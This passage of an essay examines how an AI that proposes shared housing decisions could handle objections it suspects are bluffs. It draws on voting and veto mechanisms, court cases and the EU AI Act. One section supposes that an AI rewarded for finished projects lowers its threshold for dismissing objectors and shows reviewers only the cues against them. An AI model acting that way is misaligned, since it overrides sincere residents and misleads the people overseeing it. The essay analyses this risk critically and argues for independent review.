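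This guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust every feature separately, which it often can't. In a courtyard, for example, more trees leave less room for bicycles. The median also does little for a lone sincere objector. If nine residents give a ramp a weight of 0 and the tenth gives it 30, the median is 0. It would still be 0 if she claimed 300, so she can't gain by exaggerating, but her real weight of 30 has no effect either.

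### Averaging moral preferences

An average would count some of her 30, but it rewards exaggeration. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal to settle moral dilemmas for self-driving cars by averaging people's preferences. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of weights, such as how much the age of the people at risk matters, and uses the average list to decide. In the paper's model, the weights in every list have the same overall magnitude, so people can't gain influence just by naming bigger numbers, but they can still change the weights relative to one another.

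The model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group agrees. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. Under the model's formulas, if the two groups care about unrelated things, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes, and a lone objector among ten residents wins about 7%. If the groups' preferences are close to opposite (150 degrees apart), the 30% minority wins about 13%.

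Under averaging, the minority does worse if people are strategic. Suppose the majority cares only about the first of two features, and a minority of 30% cares only about the second. If the majority reports weights of 0.90 on the first feature and −0.43 on the second, its pretended dislike of the second feature cancels the minority's reported preference, and the average gives weight only to the first. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this. The minority may respond by changing its own report, and sometimes both sides keep changing their reports indefinitely. But in any equilibrium where each side sticks to one report, the majority wins every dispute. Averaging therefore favors whichever large group can coordinate its answers, while a unanimity rule lets one person exploit the rest by feigning an objection.

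Choosing one resident by lot and following her wishes removes the incentive to lie, because a resident's answer matters only if she is chosen, and then she does best by telling the truth. But among ten residents, a lone objector would have only a 10% chance of stopping the rebuild, however badly it would hurt her.

### Why compensation fails in large groups

If a proposal is worth more to its supporters than it costs its opponents, the supporters could pay the opponents to accept it. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies groups in which everyone must agree and only each person knows what the proposal is worth to her. It proves that, under very mild conditions and when these values are independent, the chance that the group accepts a proposal that is worthwhile overall goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody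 knows the proposal is worthwhile overall.

The earlier invented example, with 90% of residents at +10 and 10% at −30, shows why. Let q₁ be the chance that the proposal goes ahead if a given resident claims to support it, and q₂ the chance if she claims to oppose it.

An opponent will agree to take part only if her average payment is at least 30q₂. A supporter who pretends to be an opponent would get this payment and would also gain 10 whenever the proposal went ahead, for a total of at least 40q₂. To keep her honest, the AI has to make honesty worth as much, so her own payment must be at least 40q₂ − 10q₁. (If that is negative, she pays in.) The residents fund the payments themselves, so the average payment can't be above zero:

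0.9 × (40q₂ − 10q₁) + 0.1 × 30q₂ ≤ 0

This simplifies to q₁ ≥ 4.3q₂, so the proposal must be over four times as likely to go ahead if she claims to support it as if she claims to oppose it. One answer can easily make that much difference in a group of two or three people. It can do so in a group of a thousand only if a very small number of opponents can stop the proposal, in which case the proposal almost never goes ahead.

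Outside money would solve the problem, but at a high price. To be certain of going ahead in a building with a thousand residents, the AI would have to pay each of them 30, or 30,000 in total, for a proposal with an average net value of 6,000. A sincere objector is safe under any such scheme because she can always refuse, but without outside money her neighbours rarely get their rebuild. The AI could do better than any payment rule allows if it could check some of what people claim, for instance by finding out who uses the ramp and compensating only them.

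### A limited number of vetoes

Another way to discourage bluffing is to make people choose which objections matter most to them. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that this can work without payments if the same people make many similar decisions.

In their example, two people decide between two options, and each prefers one of them by either 1 or 2 units. With only one decision, both would always claim 2. With two decisions, the rule can require each person to say which one she cares about more, and she has no reason to lie. With many decisions, each person has to report each level of preference as often as she would be expected to feel it. If all four possibilities (1 or 2 units in either direction) are equally likely, she reports each in a quarter of the decisions. If she claims 2 where she feels 1, she then has to claim 1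 somewhere she feels 2.

Jackson and Sonnenschein show that as the number of decisions grows, people report almost all their preferences truthfully and the outcomes approach efficiency. The remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it could take four times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel's *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022) corrects a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of approximate truthfulness.

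Their method rations statements about preferences, but an AI could ration vetoes in a similar way. Suppose it makes ten proposals a year and gives each resident one veto. One resident would gain 10 from each of eight proposals, lose 2 from another and lose 30 from the last. She would block both harmful proposals if vetoes were unlimited, but with only one she saves it for the larger loss, so her neighbours still get the proposal she barely minds.

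The limit also discourages bluffing. If she vetoes a proposal worth 10 to her to try to get an extra 50, she can't use that veto to prevent the loss of 30. The bluff is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than two in three, compared with one in six when vetoes are unlimited. But she gives up no later protection by bluffing with a veto left over at the end of the year, unless she can carry it forward. The limit also works only if a veto is most valuable to her on proposals that harm her. If the AI paid 50 to anyone who used a veto and went ahead anyway, she would gain 50 wherever she used it.

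A sincere person who objects alone is protected only until she runs out of vetoes. If each of twenty proposals independently has a 10% chance of harming her, she should expect two harmful ones, but has a 32% chance of facing three or more. Someone with unusual needs will usually face more than her neighbours. Jackson and Sonnenschein's budgets allow for this because they depend on each person's own expected preferences, but a rule that gives everyone the same number of vetoes doesn't. Their method also lets people reject only the whole package of decisions, because someone who could opt out case by case might lie and then escape the consequences. This protects people much less than a veto over each proposal would.

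The AI would also have to know in advance how often each person is likely to object sincerely. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) derives a limit on the errors such budgets produce when this estimate is wrong, and shows that no other method without payments can improve on that limit. If the AI knows nothing about these frequencies, and in a new building it would start out knowing almost nothing, the advantage of a budget may disappear. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a decision-maker who delegates several decisions to one better-informed person and plans for the worst case. Under some symmetry conditions, she gains nothing by linking the decisions.

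### The proportional veto

Another rule, the proportional veto, lets a group with x% of the voters block roughly x% of the options in a single decision. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, trace the idea to Dennis Mueller's procedure for deciding how to fund public goods. Each person submits a proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and people take turns crossing out one option until only one remains.

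If there are m options and n voters, a group of t voters can block

⌈m × t / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. In Kondratev and Ianovski's example, five voters rank six options, so each voter can block one. Three of the voters put option c first, but the other two put it last and block it. Four options are somebody's last choice and therefore fall. A group of three voters can block a fifth, because they all prefer the same three alternatives. The remaining option, a, wins. Nobody ranks it last, but nobody ranks it higher than third either, and two of the voters who wanted c rank it fifth.

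Bluffing is less attractive under this rule because someone who vetoes an option she likes can't use that veto on one she hates. But the rule isn't strategyproof. In Mueller's procedure, someone who knows that another person will veto the option she likes least does better to use her own veto on a different one.

A lone objector's veto power depends on the list of options. With ten residents and only two options, the proposal and the status quo, the formula gives her no veto (2 × 1 / 10 rounds up to 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 0). With eleven options, she can veto one. But if five of the eleven would replace her ramp with steps, she needs four allies to block them all. An AI that drew up the list could therefore weaken her veto by adding similar plans, even unintentionally. Her neighbours could also veto the status quo, which she could always keep under unanimity.

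In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) adapt the proportional veto to cases where an AI can write practically unlimited options. They apply it to AI-written statements meant to express what a divided group agrees on. Each group of voters can block a share of everything the AI might write. For instance, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it. If a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insult.

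Chooi and colleagues found in tests on simulated preferences that some ordinary voting rules picked statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. But they point out that the mix of statements the AI tends to produce determines each group's influence, so people have to accept that mix first. One resident among a thousand could block only about 0.1% of what the AI might propose, which is enough to stop a plan aimed at her personally but not a common kind of plan that happens to hurt her.

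### Land assembly districts

In 2008, the legal scholars Michael Heller and Roderick Hills proposed a rule for cases where a developer needs every house on a block. Under their plan for land assembly districts, the owners in a neighbourhood decide by majority vote whether to sell, and they share the proceeds. An owner who dislikes the deal can opt out and claim the compensation the law already guarantees when a government takes property, usually the market price.

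In a made-up example, ten owners each have a house with a market price of 100, and a developer offers 1,500 for all ten. If at least six owners accept, everyone gets 150. Without a district, the last owner to sell could demand most of the developer's profit. In a district, she gets a tenth of any increase, so if she persuades the others to hold out and the developer raises the offer to 1,600, she receives only 10 more.

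The rule mainly stops one owner from gaining at her neighbours' expense. It doesn't end strategic refusals, because the group as a whole can still bargain hard. It also harms a lone sincere objector. An owner who wouldn't willingly leave for less than 300 gets 150 if her neighbours outvote her, or only 100 if she opts out. Edith Macefield, who turned down about $1 million for her house in Seattle, could have lost it under such a rule if most of her neighbours had wanted to sell. An AI could give larger shares to people with known special needs, but it would have to set those shares before anyone knew about the offer, or owners would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

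### Answering the objection

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by vote or unanimity. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Pete Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains that the group must properly consider and answer objections, but doesn't have to satisfy the people who raise them. A serious flaw that nobody can answer prevents rough consensus, even if only one person points it out and a hundred want to go ahead. The group may still have rough consensus when a hundred people object, if they give no reason that it hasn't already dealt with.

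The objector's motive is therefore irrelevant. An engineer may point out a security flaw only because his employer sells a rival product, but the group still has to deal with the flaw. Resnick also warns against trading objections, where two people each agree to ignore the flaw in the other's proposal, because both flaws would remain. If someone invents a problem to win an unrelated concession, the group should answer the problem without granting the concession.

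An AI could treat a resident's complaint about night-time delivery vans in the same way. It would check how loud the vans would be in her bedroom, then change the route, fit better windows, or explain why the noise wouldn't reach her. The AI wouldn't need to know whether she was bluffing to get something else, such as a parking space, because it would respond only to the noise problem, though she might still get better windows.

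This works best when people share a standard for a good answer. Engineers can usually test whether a protocol fails under heavy traffic. But a resident who simply doesn't want strangers in her courtyard at night hasn't made a mistake anyone could correct. Her neighbours could listen carefully, conclude that the benefits are worth it, and go ahead even though her v is −30. She would then have to live beside the vans, whereas companies can usually ignore an internet standard they dislike.

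Rough consensus therefore protects a lone objector if she can state a problem that the others recognise and can't answer. It gives much less protection to people who can't explain their reasons, or who have to keep them private, like a resident hiding from a violent former partner.

Somebody also has to decide whether the answer was good enough. In the Task Force, a working group's chair decides this, and participants can appeal. This judgment is easier to check than one about sincerity, because anybody can compare the objection and the answer on record. But if an AI made the proposal, answered the objection and then ruled on its own answer, the residents would need someone else to hear the appeal.

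## What would entitle an AI to judge a person's sincerity?

An AI could be good at detecting insincere objections and still not be entitled to act on its judgment. Similarly, a doctor who correctly guesses that a patient wants an operation still has to ask her. Whether an AI may override a refusal it believes is feigned depends partly on what the veto is for.

### Does it matter why someone objects?

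In 1892, a landowner named Pickles began sinking a shaft on a hillside above the springs that supplied water to the English town of Bradford. The work threatened to reduce the supply, so the town sued, alleging that he had no real plan to mine there and wanted to force the town to buy him out. The House of Lords ruled for Pickles in *Bradford v Pickles* (1895). Lord Macnaghten accepted that his real aim was to force a sale, and said he might be "churlish, selfish, and grasping". But the town had no right to the water under his land, so his motives were irrelevant.

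If a veto protects a right of this kind, its holder may use it to bargain. An AI planning to put microphones in a resident's flat would have no reason to determine whether her refusal was sincere, because either way it could only offer her money, change the plan or drop it. She would be entitled to ask 50 for something that would cost her 5. Governments sometimes override an owner's refusal, for example to build a railway, but they justify this by the railway's importance and pay the owner whether or not she was bluffing.

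On another view, a veto provides information. Buchanan and Tullock defended unanimity as a test of whether a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If a resident with v = +10 refuses, the test gives the wrong result. If the AI correctly sets her refusal aside, she ends up 10 better off than under the status quo and loses only the chance of a payment that the unanimity rule was never meant to give her.

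When creditors vote on a plan to rescue a company, an American bankruptcy court can disregard a vote that was "not in good faith". Courts have disregarded the votes of competitors who bought a company's debt to block the plan and take control. But selfishness alone isn't bad faith, judges use the power sparingly, and whoever challenges a vote has to prove bad faith.

If a refusal is only evidence of what somebody wants, as the information view holds, then silence is only evidence too. A resident with v = −30 may say nothing because she is afraid of her neighbours, and an AI with good evidence of this should stop, even though nobody has objected. An AI that questions refusals but never questions silence applies the information view only where it permits the AI to act.

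Neither view fits every proposal. A right to refuse is plausible for microphones in somebody's own flat, but much less plausible for a bicycle rack in a courtyard that ten people share. Pickles won because the water was under his own land, so his case gives little support to a right to refuse the rack. Someone other than the AI should decide in advance which kinds of proposal people have a right to refuse, because the AI could override more people by classing fewer of its proposals that way.

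French law limits even an owner's rights if the motive is bad enough. A landowner, Coquerel, put up wooden structures 16 metres high, topped with metal spikes, along his boundary with a neighbour who flew airships. In *Coquerel v. Clément-Bayard* (1915), the Cour de cassation upheld a finding that he had abused his right, because the structures were of no use to his land and he had built them only to do harm. He had to pay for the airship he had damaged and remove the spikes, but he could keep the wooden structures.

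The French judges could infer the motive from the structures themselves, but an objection seldom leaves such plain evidence. Spite also differs from bluffing. A resident who would give up her own gain to stop a neighbour from getting his has a negative v, so her objection is sincere. To disregard it, an AI would need a reason other than insincerity.

### The AI as a party to the dispute

Even if the information view is right, the AI that made the proposal is badly placed to decide which refusals are false. If its developers reward it for completed projects, every objection threatens that reward, and the AI can dismiss the objection by concluding that the objector is bluffing. Training may favour whatever way of weighing evidence gets projects finished, so the AI could reach that conclusion without being dishonest.

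A small reward can make a large difference. An AI for which wrongly overriding one sincere objector is as bad as giving in to 19 bluffers should be 95% sure before it dismisses anyone. Suppose it also gains b whenever a project goes ahead, on a scale where giving in to one bluffer costs 1. It will then dismiss an objection when the probability of feigning is above

(19 − b) / 20

The threshold falls to 85% if b is 2 and to 50% if b is 9. Someone who checked the AI's probabilities would find nothing wrong with them, because only the threshold has changed.

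The AI could also distort the evidence by reporting only some of it. Suppose it checks ten independent cues, each of which is right 74.4% of the time about both sincere and feigned objections. About half of all sincere objectors will have at least three cues that wrongly suggest they are feigning. If 20% of objections are feigned and a reviewer sees only three such cues, the reviewer would estimate an 86% probability that the objector is feigning. If the reviewer also saw seven cues that pointed to sincerity, the estimate would be below 1%.

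An AI can also be biased towards inaction. If its developers penalise it for every complaint, it will probably treat every refusal as sincere, and a resident who needs a ramp will remain without one.

An obvious remedy is a separate judge, such as a second AI that gains nothing when a project goes ahead. Its training and evidence must also be independent of the first AI's. If the same company trained both systems on similar data, they will probably misunderstand the same people, and a judge that sees only the evidence the first AI selected will repeat its mistakes.

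A person could decide instead, but it should not be one of the neighbours, because each of them gains 10 if the refusal is a bluff. An outsider might defer to the AI. In the experiment on weekend plans, most people who had paid for a lie detector deferred to it when it flagged a lie. A human judge should therefore see the evidence and reach a provisional view before seeing the AI's verdict.

Residents could also agree on the judge and the rules before they know which proposals are coming, when nobody knows whether she will be the bluffer, the frustrated neighbour or the person wrongly dismissed. Their agreement would give the judge an authority that accuracy can't. But a resident with unusual needs knows that she will object more often than most, so she has good reason to refuse. People who move in later never agreed, and signing a lease that contains the rules is weak consent if flats are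 scarce.

### Whether a belief is sincere and whether it is true

American courts judge sincerity, but the Supreme Court has restricted what they may consider. *United States v. Ballard* (1944) concerned the I Am movement, whose founder, Guy Ballard, claimed to be a divine messenger who could heal incurable illnesses. Prosecutors charged members with mail fraud, which required proof that they knowingly intended to defraud. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard*, the trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the defendants sincerely believed their religious claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed that courts can't examine the truth of religious beliefs.

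Another encyclopedia article, *United States v. Ballard*, notes that the Court did not address whether juries should judge sincerity. Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented, would have barred them from judging either the sincerity or the truth of beliefs. According to a teaching text from Oxford University Press, he worried that juries would probably conclude that people don't honestly hold beliefs that seem strange.

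Federal appeals courts were still relying on the majority's rule in 2024 and 2025, according to *United States v. Ballard, 322 U.S. 78 (1944)*, Go Syfert's index of later citations.

An AI could follow a similar rule by checking facts but not values. It could measure how loud the delivery vans would be in a resident's bedroom, but it would not judge whether she is right to mind the noise, or whether God forbids her to operate an electronic lock on the Sabbath.

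Jackson's worry applies to an AI at least as much as to a jury, since an AI that has rarely seen the Sabbath rule will doubt the resident's sincerity even if it avoids judging her religion. But his solution would make it much harder to convict swindlers who present their claims as religious. An AI that never questioned sincerity would likewise have to tolerate bluffers, or adopt rules that give them little to gain.

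The comparison with fraud is also imperfect, because the jury had to decide whether the defendants believed what they said, while an AI under the unanimity rule needs to know what the objector wants. She may oppose the proposal even if she doesn't believe the reason she gives.

### A committee with too many officers

The European Court of Human Rights has considered who may judge sincerity. In January 2013, Leonidas Papavasilakis, a Greek conscript, asked to do civilian service instead of military service. His mother was a Jehovah's Witness, but he had not been baptised, so he relied on his own moral beliefs as well as his religious upbringing.

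Under Greek law, a committee of two professors, two military officers and a legal adviser was supposed to assess Papavasilakis. The professors didn't attend and nobody replaced them. The other three recommended rejecting him, partly because he had told them that people ought to obey the law and that defending oneself didn't count as violence. The defence minister followed their advice. Papavasilakis had offered to serve 15 months instead of the usual 9, and when he still refused to join the army he was fined 6,000 euros.

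In *Case of Papavasilakis v. Greece* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated a conscientious objector's freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The judges accepted that interviewing objectors is worthwhile, because some conscripts might be pretending. They declined to say whether the committee that interviewed him had understood his answers correctly. They objected to the committee's make-up, because an effective investigation requires independent investigators and he could reasonably fear that career officers wouldn't understand his convictions.

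The later stages didn't correct this. The minister was not impartial either, and Greece's highest administrative court could review only whether the decision was lawful, relying on the committee's assessment of Papavasilakis.

Greece defended the committee by citing its high acceptance rate, as an AI's operator might also be tempted to do, but that rate is weak evidence of how the committee treated people whose sincerity it had to judge. In 2013, the committee accepted 158 of 172 applications, or 92%. In 97 of those 158 cases, as in Papavasilakis's case, most of the members present were officers or the legal adviser, and no professor was present. Papavasilakis answered that nearly all the successful applicants were active Jehovah's Witnesses, while the 14 who failed had ideological reasons like his. Greece's Ombudsman had found that the committee required only a certificate from religious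 objectors and didn't interview them, but often asked ideological objectors for sensitive personal information.

Papavasilakis also argued that officials should presume an objector sincere, much as courts presume a defendant innocent, and that his statement and peaceful record were enough. The government replied that most men own no weapons and have never been violent, so nearly all could avoid the army on that basis. The Court decided the case on the committee's independence and did not adopt his presumption.

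Requiring an AI to prove that an objection was feigned could let anyone block anything. That would be a serious problem if bluffers could gain a lot by objecting, but a much smaller one if the only remedy were worth little to them. Papavasilakis made a similar point when he noted that Greece already tested conscientious objectors by making their civilian service longer. A burden of proof can't replace an independent judge, however, because a biased judge will find that the AI has met it.

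The Court doesn't require complete separation from the military. In *Dyagilev v. Russia*, it accepted a system where most members of the recruitment commissions were structurally separate from the military and later stages could correct a commission's procedural mistakes. The Court's ruling on Greece also didn't end military involvement there. Amnesty International (2022) reports that in August 2021 a deputy defence minister rejected the appeal of another objector, Nikolas Stefanidis, on the advice of a committee that still included members of the military.

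An AI that rules on objections to its own proposals is in a worse position than the Greek committee. In earlier cases from Turkey, the Court found it understandable that objectors feared military judges, because the army could be seen as a party to the case. The AI is clearly a party, although unlike those judges it wouldn't send anyone to prison.

### Which lie detectors does the AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition systems. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the Act defines these as systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as recordings of a face or voice. A resident's willingness to drop her objection for 50 is arguably an intention, so software that judged it from her voice could fall under the definition.

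The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's text doesn't mention intentions, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* reports that the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to them. The guidelines exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data, so the ban can cover inferences from how somebody types. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

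Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk list also includes polygraphs and similar tools that police, migration, asylum or border authorities use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's changes marked.

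These duties don't apply yet. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the starting date for this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the new date covers law enforcement and border control. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes two bans that the amendments also added, on intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, but these don't affect the screening of objections.

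| Use of AI | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An employer infers from workers' voices whether they mean their objections | Banned, on the Commission's reading |
| A landlord does the same at a residents' meeting | Legal, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| An asylum authority uses a polygraph-like tool | Legal if other law permits it, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
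| A landlord judges sincerity from residents' letters, rents or past choices | Outside both the ban and the emotion recognition category |

The last row covers most of the methods an AI would use to screen objections. EUobserver, referring to chatbots and customer service tools, calls the exclusion of text-based systems a "blind spot". A landlord could use software that wrongly flags a quarter of sincere letters without breaking these rules, but using a voice analyser with the same error rate would carry legal duties. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, may still apply to the letters.

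### Notice, reasons and an appeal

Whatever the law requires, an AI that doubts an objection should tell the objector before anyone decides on the objection. The resident in the noisy flat needs to hear of the AI's doubts before the vans start running, while her explanation can still change the outcome.

The notice has to give reasons she can answer, such as "You chose a flat that was 5 decibels noisier to save 20 a month", rather than just "your sincerity score is 0.31". She should also see the evidence in her favour, so that she can tell whether the AI has left any out.

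The AI Act contains partial versions of both safeguards. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Act requires organisations to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system. It also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that are based on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. Neither provision helps a resident whose landlord's software only reads her letters, unless that software is high-risk for some other reason.

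An objector's chance to answer shouldn't depend on how well she writes. She should be able to talk to somebody, or bring a friend who can explain for her. If she is hiding from a violent former partner, she could tell an independent person in confidence, who would report only that the objection should stand. This would have spared the Greek objectors some of their questions, though it requires people to trust whoever hears the secret.

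An appeal should go to someone who can reconsider the facts, which the Greek court couldn't do, and the proposal should wait until the appeal is over. But many people never appeal. Suppose (with invented figures) that an AI wrongly dismisses 40 sincere objectors a year, that half of them appeal, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes she sees. Appeals would correct 16 of the dismissals and leave 24 in place. If she reviewed every dismissal automatically, she would correct 32. Automatic review would most help people with two jobs, poor English or little faith that anybody will believe them, who are also the least likely to appeal.

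Such procedures reduce mistakes but don't justify every decision that follows them. If the veto protects a right, the resident shouldn't have to defend her motives, even at a fair hearing.

### What the AI can do short of dismissal

Often nobody has to judge whether an objection is sincere. The AI can ask everyone who objects what change would lead them to agree. Because everyone gets the same question, the AI doesn't accuse anybody, and the answers may solve the problem.

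The AI can wait, but only if it expects to learn something. Suppose a courtyard rebuild would be worth 1 a month to each of ten residents. If the AI waited three months and the objection was feigned, they would lose 30 in total. If it wrongly dismissed a sincere objection from a resident with v = −30, she would lose as much on her own, perhaps permanently. During the delay, the AI could have the noise in her bedroom tested or find out when the landlord let the quiet flat.

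The AI can also narrow the proposal to exclude the objector. Suppose again that it wants to send each flat's electricity readings to an energy company in return for a discount of 10 a month. For one resident, sharing her readings is as bad as losing 15 a month, so her v is −5. If the AI goes ahead with only the other flats, she shares nothing and gets no discount, which leaves her at 0. A resident for whom sharing is only as bad as losing 4 has v = +6, and would lose that 6 by objecting. Neither resident can gain by misstating her preference or stop her neighbours from taking part.

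This is better than any test of sincerity where it is possible. It doesn't work for a rebuilt courtyard or a noisy van, which affect everyone. It can also fail less obviously, as when the energy company already knows the building's total and can subtract the other nine flats to work out the tenth.

If the AI still suspects a bluff, it should be careful about saying so. If it called a resident "probably not sincere" without giving her a chance to reply, neighbours who heard this might treat her as a cheat, even if the AI had let her objection stand.

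Some people will still refuse after all of this. Suppose a resident who cycles every day objects to a plan for a bicycle rack in the shared courtyard, gives no reason and wants no changes to the plan. The AI can drop the plan or give an independent reviewer everything it knows. The reviewer could let the plan go ahead if the residents had agreed beforehand that she could set aside a feigned objection, and if she was sure enough that this one was feigned. The residents could still unbolt the rack if she turned out to be wrong.
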